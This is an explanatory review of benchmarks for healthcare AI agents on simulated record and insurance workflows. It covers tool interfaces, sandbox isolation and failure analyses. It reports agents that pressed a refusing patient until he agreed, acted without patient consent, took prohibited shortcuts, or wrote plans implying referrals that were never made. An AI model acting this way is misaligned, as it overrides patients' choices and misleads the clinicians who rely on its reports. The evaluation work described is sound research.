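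Liu and colleagues attribute part of GPT-5.5's lead to its more thorough searches. On the tasks where it beat Claude Opus 4.6, it made considerably more tool calls and reported the chart's contents more accurately. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 said one patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine that the record listed. But models that made more calls did not always complete more tasks. Kimi K2.6 made slightly more calls than GPT-5.5 and completed far fewer tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 came third with the fewest calls.

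Averaged over the models, 50.4% of the failed checkpoints were errors in clinical reasoning and 18.8% were failures to carry out an action. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that when these two failed to carry out an action, they had usually described the right order in their notes but never created it.

One such failure came in the trial with the 47 diagnoses. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of the hormone cortisol caused by a problem outside the adrenal glands. She had reported fatigue and unstable blood pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the relevant records but mistook her condition for the primary form, in which the problem is in the glands themselves. It recommended the drug fludrocortisone, which she did not need and which could raise her blood pressure further. It also wrote that she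 needed an urgent cardiology referral but did not create one. It passed two of the six checkpoints.

In a hospital, a doctor who read that plan might assume the referral had been made. A grader that read only the plan could make the same mistake, but searching the server would show that no referral existed.

*PhysicianBench* still simplifies how orders work. None of its tools can change or delete a record, so an agent that orders 300 mEq of potassium by mistake cannot withdraw the order. It can only add a correct order or send a message about the error. The FHIR server also lacks the dose checks that a hospital's software would apply.

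### Checking both the answer and the record

An agent can also complete a task correctly but report it wrongly. In *FHIR-AgentEval*, Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox of 43 tasks about managing appointments and arranging genetic tests. Each task runs on a resettable server, and fixed checks cover both the agent's reply and the state of the server afterwards. If an agent tells a patient that an appointment is at 10:00 but books it for 11:00, checking only the reply or only the booking could miss the mistake.

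The study compared five versions of an agent. Some could look up the FHIR specification during a task, and some had a long-term memory built with or without that specification. Memory consistently improved results and reduced errors such as choosing the wrong tool or confusing resource types. The best version with memory improved success by 9.1% on tasks held out from its training.

This supports the finding from *MedAgentBench v2* that agents benefit from notes on past failures, and the held-back tasks make it harder to explain the gain as memorized answers. However, the evidence is limited, because a 9.1% improvement would be at most about four tasks even if all 43 had been held back.

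### Keeping the sandbox closed

A record server needs no connection to real services, so every search and order can go to a container on the same machine, on a private network with no internet access. In *PhysicianBench*, a message to a patient is stored as a record in the database, so researchers can test whether an agent would send alarming news to the wrong person without anyone receiving it.

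The harness usually needs an outside connection because most of the strongest models run on their developers' computers. It can pass text to the model and receive tool calls without letting the agent open web pages, as long as the researchers also switch off any web search that the model's provider offers.

Additional tools can give an agent new ways out of the simulated environment. The calculator in *MedAgentBench v2* evaluates expressions written in Python, a general-purpose programming language. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues restricted what it could run, but such restrictions are notoriously hard to make secure in Python. Blocking network access for the calculator's container adds a second layer of protection. Builders should also turn off any server feature that notifies outside programs when a record changes.

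Working with real records requires more precautions. *RESCUE*, a system of agents that screens patients for rare diseases, ran on the data warehouse of a large children's hospital. Its developers turned off the agents' web browsing so they could not accidentally send patient information outside, and routed all model calls through a service inside the hospital's protected network. By contrast, HealthRex's *SimEHR*, a simulated record system with screens, runs on the user's own machine and never accesses live patient records.

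Data from de-identified charts still leaves a sandbox with a closed network when the model runs elsewhere, because each search result is sent to the model's provider. The hospital that supplied the charts may not allow this, in which case the researchers need either a model they can run themselves or synthetic charts.

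## Simulating whole applications and their workflow rules

A record server stores any valid order from any program that can reach it. In *PhysicianBench*, an agent can create a referral, but no clinic receives it and nobody has to approve it. A workflow simulator also reproduces the applications that staff use to pass work to one another. Its rules determine who may take each step, the order of the steps, and what each step changes in the other applications. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) describes what such a test can measure, such as whether the agent routes work correctly, recovers from interruptions and hands over a complete case.

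Ten of the 20 applications in *χ-Bench* belong to the insurer, five to the clinic and five to care management, a service in which nurses phone high-risk patients and plan their support between visits. The applications have 151 REST endpoints, and agents can use 87 of them as MCP tools. Besides the 50 patients, the data includes about 90 invented healthcare workers, because the rules depend on who is acting.

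### Order, role and side effects

A workflow simulator needs a state machine, which is a list of the statuses a case can have and the permitted moves between them. A much smaller one than the 29-status version in *χ-Bench*, with invented names, could look like this:

```
legal_moves = {
  ("draft", "submitted"): "clinic staff",
  ("submitted", "nurse review"): "intake staff",
  ("nurse review", "approved"): "nurse",
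  ("nurse review", "physician review"): "nurse",
  ("physician review", "approved"): "physician",
  ("physician review", "denied"): "physician",
}
```

In *χ-Bench*, the insurer's nurses can approve a request, ask for more information or pass the case to a physician. When an agent tries to change a case's status, the program checks the change against a list of allowed moves. It refuses if the move isn't on the list or the agent has the wrong role. A nurse who tried to deny a request would get an error, because the list has no move from "nurse review" to "denied".

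Some rules also depend on the case's history. If a clinic appeals a denial, an independent reviewer has to decide the appeal, so the simulator must record who made the first decision.

A single action can change several applications. A clinic's submission opens a case at the insurer, adds an entry to the event log, and may assign a reviewer or send a letter. These changes are atomic, so either all of them happen or none do. Otherwise a fault halfway through could leave the clinic waiting for a decision on a request the insurer never received.

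Chen and colleagues extend the POMDP, the formal model *PhysicianBench* also uses, to cover handoffs. They add a set of roles, an order in which the roles take over, and a shared workspace. Each role has its own instructions and tools, and starts from what the previous role left in the workspace, including any mistakes.

### One request from clinic to insurer

One trial involved a 45-year-old with breast cancer and a family history of breast and ovarian cancer, who needed a genetic test for inherited cancer risk. The agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the DeepAgents harness, looked up the chart and the insurer's policy, filled in the request form and wrote a letter of medical necessity explaining why the patient needed the test. After 55 steps it had submitted everything, and the simulator had returned the number of a new intake record.

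The first three rows below follow that trial. The others show one way the case could continue through the insurer's workflow.

| Step | State at the clinic | State at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a case and completes the form | Open case with a completed form | No record |
| It writes the letter and assembles the packet | Packet ready to send | No record |
| It submits the packet | Case submitted, no further edits | New intake record |
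| Intake staff route the request | Waiting for a decision | Case in a nurse's queue |
| The nurse cannot confirm one criterion | Waiting for a decision | Nurse's findings, case in a physician's queue |
| The physician decides to approve the test | Waiting for a decision | Physician's decision and reasons |
| The insurer finalizes the decision | Waiting for a decision | Case approved after a 12-point check |
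| The insurer sends its letter | Approval letter and authorization number | Record of the letter |

If the insurer had refused, the clinic could have appealed, first to an independent reviewer at the insurer and then to an outside review organization.

In the actual trial, the harness crashed after the submission but before the verifier could score it, so the trial counted as a failure. Such crashes occurred in 56 of the 6,750 trials in the main experiment.

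### The handbook and the tasks

The software enforces only some of the rules. The rest are in a handbook of 1,290 documents, which Chen and colleagues developed with clinicians and operations leaders at Johns Hopkins Medicine. It contains procedures for each role, instructions for the tools, and a library of medical and insurance policies, including anonymized ones from real institutions. The task instructions give the agent's role and the case, but the agent has to find the right procedure in the handbook. Every task requires the handbook, and researchers must request access to it, according to *chi-bench*, the release page from Actava AI, the company behind the benchmark.

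The benchmark has 25 tasks each for the clinic, the insurer and care management. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the candidate cases, and each expected action had to cite a handbook section or workflow step. Automatic checks cut 523 candidates to 172. Annotators worked through cases on the simulator's screens to record a correct solution, and clinicians reviewed and edited them. Chen and colleagues chose the final 75.

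The insurer tasks start at five points, from intake to a peer-to-peer call with the treating doctor, because staff often take over a case that someone else began.

### Results

Chen and colleagues tested 30 harness-model pairs, with three trials per task. The table shows five of them. All figures are pass@1 except those in the last column.

| Harness and model | All tasks | Clinic | Insurer | Care management | pass^3, all tasks |
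|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 18.7% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 18.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 24.0% | 34.7% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.4% | 24.0% | 17.3% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 32.0% | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GLM-5.1 | 18.7% | 18.7% | 33.3% | 4.0% | 12.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the best score on the clinic's tasks but passed only one of its 75 care-management trials. With 25 tasks in each domain, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Costs varied far more than scores. A trial cost an average of $6.47 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.27 with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model.

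On the clinic's tasks, agents across all 30 pairs passed 37.8% of trials in which they had to submit a complete packet. They passed 1.6% when required documents were missing or inadequate, and 2.2% when the chart lacked evidence and they had to go back to the doctor who ordered the treatment. Agents were much better at sending a request than at noticing that it was not ready. A clinic might miss this weakness in a demonstration that used a complete chart.

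Agents failed 17 of the 75 tasks in all 90 attempts. These tasks may be very hard, or their answer keys may be faulty. Chen and colleagues had one healthcare worker, who had not helped build the benchmark, attempt 15 tasks. The worker completed 13, including all five from the clinic. Three of those five were of kinds that agents almost always failed, so those kinds of task are possible, though some of the 17 may still have faulty answer keys. Because the worker attempted only 15 tasks, the 87% success rate has a wide 95% interval, from about 62% to 96%, but that is still far above the best agent's score.

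These agents used models from spring 2026, and newer models have since scored much higher on many medical benchmarks. *InclusionMed* (2026), published in November, tested 22 models on *χ-Bench* and four other medical benchmarks. Every model scored lower on *χ-Bench* than its average on the other four. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 48.9 on all five and at least 55 on the other four, so it scored at most about 25% on *χ-Bench* (5 × 48.9 − 4 × 55 = 24.5). That is close to Claude Opus 4.7's score in the spring, although the two studies may have used different settings.

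The record has risen at least once. Backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* credits the new record to Claude Opus 4.8, a model released between those two. But the best average over the five benchmarks in *InclusionMed* was 49.1, so none of its models can have passed half the tasks in *χ-Bench*.

### An agent on each side

In the main experiment, an agent handles either the clinic's part of a case or the insurer's. Chen and colleagues also ran 23 of the clinic's tasks from end to end, with one GPT-5.5 agent at the clinic and another at the insurer. According to Actava AI, the clinic's agent works first, then a relay passes the result to the insurer's agent, which takes over. A trial passed only if both sides passed every check.

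GPT-5.5 passed 30.4% of these tasks when it played only the clinic, but none when there was an agent on each side. Two requests never reached the insurer, 18 cases never got a finished decision from the insurer's physician, and five failed the final judgement. These counts total 25, so some cases presumably failed in more than one way. Five tasks required a peer-to-peer call, but no agent requested one.

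Some of this drop is expected, because a case passes only if both sides succeed. If they succeeded independently, at 30.4% for the clinic and the 32.0% that GPT-5.5 scored on the insurer's tasks, about 10% of the cases would pass. That is roughly two of the 23, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in ten. The insurer's agent also had a longer job than usual, because it had to take each case from intake to decision, and only five of the 25 ordinary insurer tasks start at intake. The 0% is therefore weak evidence that agents have special trouble working with each other, but much better evidence that success on one side's tasks poorly predicts whether the whole process will work.

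Hospitals and insurers may soon face this situation. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes work with the insurer Cigna Healthcare, the clinical software company Abridge, and others on agents for tasks such as authorization requests.

The "marathon" sessions of 25 tasks, in which agents averaged 3.8%, also show how work can stall between applications. On the clinic's tasks, neither of the two agents submitted any requests. They scored 8.0%, or two tasks in 25, presumably on tasks that should end without one. A shortage of memory does not explain the result, because both agents scored about the same despite having very different context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). GPT-5.5 filled its window and had to condense its history about five times per session, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a much larger window and never filled it.

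### Removing parts of the handbook

Chen and colleagues reran GPT-5.5 without the procedures for each role, without the medical library, and without either. On the insurer's tasks, removing the procedures lowered its score from 32.0% to 17.3%, but removing the medical library barely changed it. Care-management scores stayed close to zero throughout.

On the clinic's tasks, the agent did slightly better with neither part of the handbook than with only one. Chen and colleagues explain that an agent with one part kept checking and would not submit when it was unsure, while an agent with neither part submitted its packet and the verifier accepted it. If that is right, the verifier passes some requests from an agent that has not read the rules, and a real insurer might reject them.

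Even with the full handbook, agents opened only 29.3% of the policies that the correct solutions cite. Pairs that opened more of them tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.77 across the 30 pairs). This doesn't prove that reading caused the higher scores, because a better model may both read more and reason better. In care management, though, agents opened an average of 82.3% of the relevant policies in successful trials and 62.9% in failed ones.

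### How the agents failed

Chen and colleagues sorted all 5,886 failed trials into seven categories.

| Category | Share of failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 35.4% | The agent had the relevant facts but reached the wrong medical or procedural conclusion |
| Unfinished workflow | 23.3% | It never took a required step |
| Stuck or abstained | 15.6% | It ran out of time, repeated itself or refused to act |
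| Policy misreading | 13.2% | It misread the text of a rule |
| Tool errors | 10.7% | It made faulty calls, mostly in the DeepAgents harness |
| Harness faults | 1.0% | The surrounding software crashed |
| Hallucination | 0.8% | It recorded something that the evidence contradicted or did not support |

The distinction between clinical reasoning errors and policy misreadings is imprecise. For most trials, Claude Opus 4.7 summarized what went wrong, and a program then sorted the summaries by keyword, putting any that mentioned a "policy" or a "section" in the policy category. The finding about unfinished workflows is more reliable because the event log records whether a required step took place.

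In one of these, Grok 4.3 had gathered the evidence for a patient's shoulder operation but saved the request form with no answers in it. The simulator returned a list of 16 missing fields. The agent had every value it needed, but it stopped and recommended next steps instead of taking them. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu and colleagues found the same gap between describing an action and taking it.

### A simulator for hospital administration

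*χ-Bench* covers only US managed care, in which insurers review treatments before paying for them. Lee, Son and Choi (2026) simulate hospitals' own administrative work in *H-AdminSim*. They note that a large hospital's administrative departments can process more than 10,000 requests a day, and that earlier research had mostly covered conversations between patients and doctors or isolated office tasks. Their simulator generates data, uses several agents to simulate the workflow, and scores the results with detailed rubrics.

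*H-AdminSim* also connects to FHIR so that researchers can run the same kind of test for hospitals with different systems. It is therefore the better choice for a hospital outside the United States or for a comparison between hospitals. *χ-Bench* is better for testing whether an agent can find and apply the right rule among hundreds of documents. Hospitals that share a data format may still follow different procedures, so a builder who moves either simulator to a new hospital has to find out how its staff work.

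### Whose rules should a simulator enforce?

Staff in real offices sometimes break the written rules. Suppose a clinic's handbook forbids sending a request before every document is attached. Experienced staff send it anyway and forward the pathology report the next day, because the insurer allows it and the patient gets an answer sooner. If the simulator blocks the early request, an agent that works the way the staff do will fail. But if the simulator allows it and the verifier ignores it, an agent that never checked the documents will also pass.

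The simulator should block the same actions that the real software blocks for staff. If the insurer's website rejects incomplete requests, the simulator should too, because the agent will have to deal with those rejections at work. If only the handbook forbids them, the simulator should let the request through and record it, and the verifier should report the breach. A simulator that blocked everything the handbook forbids would make agents look more obedient than they are, because they could never break a rule.

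*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases based on the real work of patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has recommended. Experienced advocates specified the required outcomes and prohibited actions for each case. The simulator checks every action for permission and evidence, but a run can still reach the required outcomes after an improper action.

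Across 1,974 runs with 14 models, 921 reached every required outcome. In 254 of those (28%), the agent broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission, such as the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but in only 52.5% did it do so without breaking a rule. With both figures, a hospital can look at the breaches and decide which ones it would tolerate from its own staff.

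Consulting advocates does not fully establish which rules an office follows, because they may describe how a case should go rather than how their colleagues handle it. To learn the actual rules, builders would have to study the office's logs or watch its staff. They should not copy every habit they find. For example, an agent should not press patients for consent even if staff often did.

In *χ-Bench*, the handbook conflicts with the scoring. Under the handbook, a nurse who phones a patient about a care program may briefly clarify the facts, but must then accept a clear refusal as final and close the case. In 15 of the 25 care-management tasks, the simulated patient begins by refusing. The verifier passes the agent only if the patient eventually agrees to join, clearly and without pressure, so an agent that closes the case as the handbook requires fails.

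One of these patients, who had kidney failure and diabetes, told GPT-5.4 he was fine with his routine. The agent kept reframing the offer until he agreed. Chen and colleagues rightly count this as a failure and write that the agent should have closed the case after his first refusal. But closing it then would also have failed under their scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 passed a similar task by being open about the program's limits and promising the patient it would not contact her daughter.

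Agents passed 4.4% of trials with patients who refused, compared with 11.5% with willing patients. The lower pass rate counts as failures both agents that pressed too hard and any that accepted the refusal. These tasks make up a fifth of the benchmark, so researchers studying whether agents respect a refusal should rescore them, counting a properly closed case as a pass.

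## Tool interfaces: REST calls, MCP tools and the notes that describe them

Two simulators with the same charts and rules can give an agent very different tool interfaces, and any of the differences can change its score. The builders decide whether the agent writes its own web requests or calls ready-made functions, how many functions it gets and what arguments they take. They also decide how much data a call returns, what happens after an error and how much of the interface to explain to the agent.

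### One search written two ways

Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *FHIR-AgentBench*, asked agents when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 on a certain day. One agent wrote a FHIR query equivalent to this one, in which XXX stands for the patient's identifier:

```
GET /Observation?code=9279-1&date=2133-12-31&patient=XXX
```

The query is valid, and 9279-1 is the LOINC code for respiratory rate. But this dataset uses a local code, 220210, so the server returned nothing and the agent concluded that the chart had no respiratory rate for that day. In fact, the chart had a rate of 21 at 2:00 a.m.

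A curated tool takes over most of the query. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, gave their agents a search tool with only two arguments:

```
{
  "name": "fhir_query",
  "arguments": {"resource_type": "Observation", "patient_fhir_id": "XXX"}
}
```

This tool fetches all of the patient's observations and keeps them in a workspace, where the agent can examine them with Python. After printing a few records to see how the hospital names its measurements, the agent could finish the search like this:

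```
low = [o for o in retrieved_resources["Observation"]
       if o["code"]["coding"][0]["display"] == "Respiratory Rate"
       and o["effectiveDateTime"].startswith("2133-12-31")
       and o["valueQuantity"]["value"] < 23]
print(min(o["effectiveDateTime"] for o in low))
```

The agent no longer has to guess the right code in advance, but it now has to sort through every blood test and vital sign in the chart.

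### Which tools to offer, and how many

Chen and colleagues chose the 87 tools in *χ-Bench* by hand from 151 endpoints to match what staff can do on screen. With all 151, an agent might find a shortcut that no employee has, such as changing a case's status without filling in the form. The tools sit on three servers, with 30 for the clinic, 41 for the insurer and 16 for care management. This selection suits tests of an agent that takes over a clerk's work, but is less suitable for one that a hospital will connect through a vendor's programming interface, which may offer functions that no screen has.

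Other builders offer far fewer tools. Knorr and colleagues used three: the search tool, Python, and one for submitting the answer. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 18 tools. Nine read the record, three write to it, and most of the others are for interviewing the patient. One of the reading tools covers laboratory results, vital signs and microbiology, which another builder might have split into three.

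Describing many tools takes up space in the model's context, so some harnesses hide the tools behind a search function. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested this by changing only that feature of its own harness. When the tools were hidden, a model had to search for the one it needed and then run it through a wrapper called `tool_call`. But the models tended to call the tool directly by name, and the harness rejected the call.

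This happened to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, in 95 of 96 runs on medical calculations. Its score there stayed the same, but it used three times as many tokens, even though the feature was meant to save context. On questions about long patient histories, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues recommend letting models call a tool directly once they have found it.

*CliniCARE-Bench* gives the agent what its developers call a governed tool layer. In its 750 cases, the agent answers questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan, using evidence from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified hospital database with 41 tables. The agent works mainly through tools for clinical categories such as medications, notes, imaging and orders, and queries the database directly only as a fallback. The tools can read only one patient's chart at a time and do not combine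 or summarize records, so the agent has to notice when a note contradicts a lab result. The agent can also calculate severity scores in a closed computing environment and search a fixed collection of clinical policies.

The environment is meant to measure clinical investigation rather than skill at writing database queries. It logs every tool call so that researchers can replay it. In tests of 16 combinations of model and harness, accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. When correct verdicts counted only if the agent reached them without a prohibited shortcut, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking changed.

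### Arguments and access

A tool for ordering potassium could accept the dose as free text, or as a number with a unit from a fixed list. If the only unit on the list is mEq, the agent cannot order 30 grams by mistake, so the test cannot show whether it would make that mistake in a hospital whose software accepts grams.

*Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a healthcare model, shows that test results can depend heavily on filling in such fields correctly. The developers tested the model on *MedAgentBench* with a running FHIR server. Before further training, it often chose the right clinical action but sent an order that the server rejected because a required field was missing or a code was wrong. After the developers trained it on similar orders for new patients and fixed a fault in their test setup, its success rate rose from 84.7% to 97.3%. The strongest general-purpose model they compared it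 with scored 93.7%, so the remaining differences between good models on this benchmark may partly reflect how well they format orders.

Builders also decide whether a tool can reach more than one chart. In the benchmark with 18 tools, every call must include a patient identifier, and most searches can be limited to one hospital admission. A stricter interface could lock all the tools to a single chart. That would protect other patients' records, but it would also prevent the agent from ordering a drug for the wrong patient, one of the more dangerous mistakes it can make. As with workflow rules, the simulator should allow that mistake if the hospital's own tools do.

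### Long results and failed searches

Lee and colleagues first tried giving models a patient's whole record, but it did not fit in the models' context windows. Questions in their benchmark require 14.5 FHIR resources on average, and the largest requires more than 2,000. A tool can cut off a long result, as in *PhysicianBench*, or keep it outside the model's context, as in Knorr and colleagues' workspace. It can also return the result one page at a time. If an agent reads only the first page and finds no potassium result, it can't conclude that the chart has none.

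An empty result is harder to interpret than an error message. The server ran the search, so the agent gets no sign that it used the wrong code. Knorr and colleagues warn that a single malformed parameter can silently return nothing and derail otherwise correct reasoning. A more helpful tool could add that the chart contains no record of any kind with the requested code, which would prompt the agent to look for a local code.

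Some tools also fail outright. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) introduced five kinds of fault into the searches for 100 questions from *FHIR-AgentBench*, giving 500 trials under each of three conditions. Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 89 trials with no help, 108 with instructions and 130 with MedGuard, a system for handling the faults. GPT-OSS answered correctly in 133, 175 and 187. Two other models, from the Llama and Ministral families, showed no clear benefit from MedGuard. The researchers could not establish that MedGuard was better than instructions alone for any of the four models.

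The harness has to survive errors as well. In the DeepAgents harness, for example, one malformed call could end a whole *χ-Bench* trial.

### Descriptions and missing functions

Models choose tools largely from their names and descriptions, and many real descriptions are poor. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) surveyed MCP servers and found that most had at least one defect, and about 73% had repeated tool names. In experiments, the quality of a tool's description affected how likely a model was to select it.

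Rewriting a tool's description cannot add a function that the tool lacks. *AT-AT* (2026), a study outside medicine, compared rewriting descriptions with changing the tools. In one task, a phone company's customer wanted to turn on roaming. The agent found the right line directly when it had a new tool that looked up lines by phone number. With only rewritten descriptions, it had to ask the customer which line it was and then check two of them. It succeeded both times, but the extra steps gave it more chances to make a mistake.

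### Queries, turns and code in FHIR-AgentBench

The 2,931 questions in *FHIR-AgentBench* are about real patients' de-identified records. They come from an earlier collection based on the needs of more than 200 healthcare professionals. About 24% of the questions have no matching record, so the correct answer is "none" or zero.

Lee and colleagues varied three things. The agent either wrote FHIR queries or used a simple retriever, which fetches all records of one type for a patient. It worked in a single turn or over several, and it read the results as text or analysed them with Python. The table gives scores for OpenAI's o4-mini.

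| Turns | Search | Analysis | Relevant records found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | FHIR queries | Text | 43% | 25% |
| One | Retriever | Text | 58% | 22% |
| One | Retriever | Code | 58% | 33% |
| Several | Retriever | Text | 71% | 20% |
| Several | Retriever | Code | 68% | 50% |

Code made the largest difference. Without it, the agent found more of the relevant records when it took several turns but did not answer more questions, presumably because it also had far more text to read. Three other models scored between 44% and 47% with several turns and code.

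When the agent had one turn and no code, all four models did better writing queries than using the specialized retriever. The breakdown for o4-mini suggests that this advantage came from questions with no matching record rather than from finding more data. o4-mini answered 41% of those questions correctly with queries and 23% with the retriever. They make up 24% of the benchmark, so the 18-point difference adds about 4.3 points to the overall score, which more than accounts for the 3.4-point lead that queries had. Its queries found only 9% of the observations it needed, compared with 41% for the retriever.

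On those questions, a query returns nothing whether its code is right or wrong, so some of the correct answers may have come from failed searches. The study also has no results for written queries combined with code or several turns, so the 50% score does not show that the retriever is the better tool.

*FHIRPath-QA* (2026) compared similar approaches using FHIRPath, a language for selecting data from FHIR records. Excluding failed runs, models that retrieved the records first did better than those that wrote a query first. Writing the query first worked better for questions phrased as patients would ask them. No model exceeded 42% overall.

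Questions about medication were especially hard in *FHIR-AgentBench*, where o4-mini answered at most 14% of them correctly. A drug order in this data often contains only a reference to a separate record with the drug's name. One agent had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach medicine, during the last hospital visit. It retrieved 77 orders, searched them for the name and answered zero, but the correct answer was one.

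Newer models have done somewhat better. Knorr and colleagues, using their own tools on 424 of the questions, measured 47% for o4-mini, 52% for Gemini 3 Flash and 59% for GLM-5. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, by letting it practise with the same tools and rewarding correct answers, which raised its score from 20% to 77%. They attribute the gain to learning the server's conventions, which is useful in a hospital with the same conventions but might not carry over to one with different codes.

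### MCP tools or a command line

A model can also be given the same functions in different formats. In an exploratory test, Chen and colleagues turned every MCP tool in *χ-Bench* into a command the agent could type at a command line. They reran all 75 tasks three times with GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness.

| Tasks | MCP tools | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 29.3% | 28.0% |
| Insurer | 32.0% | 25.3% |
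| Care management | 1.3% | 4.0% |

Each percentage is based on 75 trials, so the command line solved one fewer trial at the clinic, five fewer at the insurer and two more in care management, for a total of 43 successes instead of 47 in 225 trials. That difference is well within chance, and results from one pairing of model and harness are weak evidence about others. The test gives builders no strong reason to prefer either format.

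### Matched charts in PatientFlowSynth

A change of interface can improve one part of an agent's work and expose a weakness in another. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates these effects. An agent searches one patient's chart with up to 12 read-only tools and decides whether the records support a claim, for example that the patient received a certain vaccine during the most recent completed visit. It must also cite the records behind its answer.

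Each question comes with four matched versions of the chart. The patient, the question and the correct search procedure stay the same, while the evidence changes:

| Vaccination records for that visit | Correct label |
|---|---|
| One marked "completed" | Supported |
| One marked "not-done" | Refuted |
| No qualifying record | Insufficient evidence |
| Both "completed" and "not-done" | Conflicting evidence |

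Some questions combine two claims. For each claim, a program sets s = 1 if there is supporting evidence and r = 1 if there is refuting evidence. The combination has s = 1 only if both claims do, and r = 1 if either does. If one claim has support and the other has no evidence, the combination has s = 0 and r = 0, which means insufficient evidence. If the records refute either claim without also supporting it, they refute the combination.

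The charts belong to 225 invented patients from Synthea, a program that generates medical histories. Each patient's chart has 32 versions, which combine four states of the first claim, four states of the second, and the presence or absence of a distracting record. Questions with one claim use eight of these versions, and questions with two claims use all 32. Each question has two forms, one that the agent can answer by searching directly and one in which it must first find a particular visit. That gives (8 + 32) × 2 = 80 tasks per patient, or 18,000 in total.

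These all come from 18 question templates, so they are not 18,000 independent clinical situations. The repetition does allow close comparisons, because two charts in a set differ only in ways the builders chose. Cuturrufo and colleagues reran the correct search on every version to confirm its answer, and tested their checks by corrupting some of the sets.

A run counts as a strict success only if it finishes with every label right and cites exactly one of the accepted sets of records. The agent must have retrieved those records itself. If the answer depends on a complete search, one of the agent's searches must also have returned everything relevant.

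### A note about finished visits

FHIR marks a vaccination that took place as "completed" but a visit that is over as "finished". An agent looking for the latest completed visit may therefore search for the status "completed", which visits don't have, and find nothing.

Cuturrufo and colleagues tested whether a note could prevent this. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on 3,600 tasks in which it first had to find a visit. It did each task once with the ordinary question and once with an added note that FHIR records a completed visit as `status=finished`, with everything else unchanged.

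| Measure | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Strict success | 40.7% | 51.3% |
| All labels correct | 61.5% | 73.0% |
| Cited records sufficient for the correct answer | 68.2% | 93.8% |
| Correct "insufficient evidence" labels | 49.2% | 29.3% |

Strict success rose by 10.6 points (95% interval 8.4 to 12.8). The last row covers only the 900 tasks in which the evidence for the main claim was insufficient, and the agent got much worse at reporting that the evidence was insufficient.

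The searches in those 900 tasks explain why. Without the note, the agent failed to retrieve the visit in 239 tasks. It therefore had no evidence, and in 235 of those tasks it gave the label "insufficient evidence". That label happened to be correct, but the agent had not examined the records that made it correct.

| Runs with insufficient evidence | Number | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note, visit not retrieved | 239 | 235 (98%) |
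| Without the note, visit retrieved | 661 | 208 (31%) |
| With the note, visit retrieved | 900 | 264 (29%) |

Once the agent had retrieved the visit, it was right less than a third of the time, with or without the note. It often treated a record as proof when the record's status or contents did not justify that. In one type of case, a hemoglobin test has the status "final" but no value, so it does not show that the patient has a result. Failed searches had hidden this weakness until the note made the searches work.

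The comparison is limited because the tasks where the agent found the visit without the note may differ from the rest. Still, in the 661 tasks where it found the visit both with and without the note, the share of correct labels fell by only 1.4 points, and the interval includes zero. Of the 226 labels that changed from right to wrong, 170 were in tasks where the agent found the visit only with the note.

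Strict success rose even on the 900 tasks with insufficient evidence, from 18.6% to 24.6%, because many of the earlier correct labels had earned no credit when the agent hadn't cited the visit or searched properly. Scoring only the label would have made the note look harmful on these tasks, and reporting only overall strict success would have hidden the increase in unsupported claims. That increase matters in a hospital because a doctor who is told that a patient has had a vaccine may not offer it, whereas one who is told that the evidence is insufficient will probably check.

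The four states of evidence are equally common in the benchmark, but they won't be in a hospital. The overall effect of such a note on an agent's errors would depend on how often the hospital's charts lack the evidence.

### Other models, notes and charts

Cuturrufo and colleagues repeated the experiment on 48 new patients, with two runs per task. Strict success rose from 37.8% to 48.9% for Luna and from 35.9% to 80.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model. Correct "insufficient evidence" labels fell by 13 to 30 points in every run with both models.

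Models from other developers gained little from the note. Strict success rose from 8.9% to 10.3% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 64.1% to 65.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and fell from 18.2% to 14.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All three changes could be due to chance. Qwen had already retrieved the visit in 99.5% of its runs without the note, so this advice could barely help it, and its failures had other causes.

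A separate study compared four notes with irrelevant notes of the same length, to rule out a benefit from extra text alone. On average, the relevant notes raised strict success by 6.8 points. The note about visits helped most. The note about lab results and other observations seemed to lower both models' scores, by 2.3 points for Luna and 8.6 for Terra, but these drops could be due to chance.

That note listed the statuses that make a result usable but left out the requirement that it have a value. Luna wrongly labelled 15 of the 32 cases with missing evidence "supported", up from 3. The incomplete wording is a plausible cause, because a partial list of conditions can look complete. It may not be the whole cause, since the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards and the notes also differed in subject.

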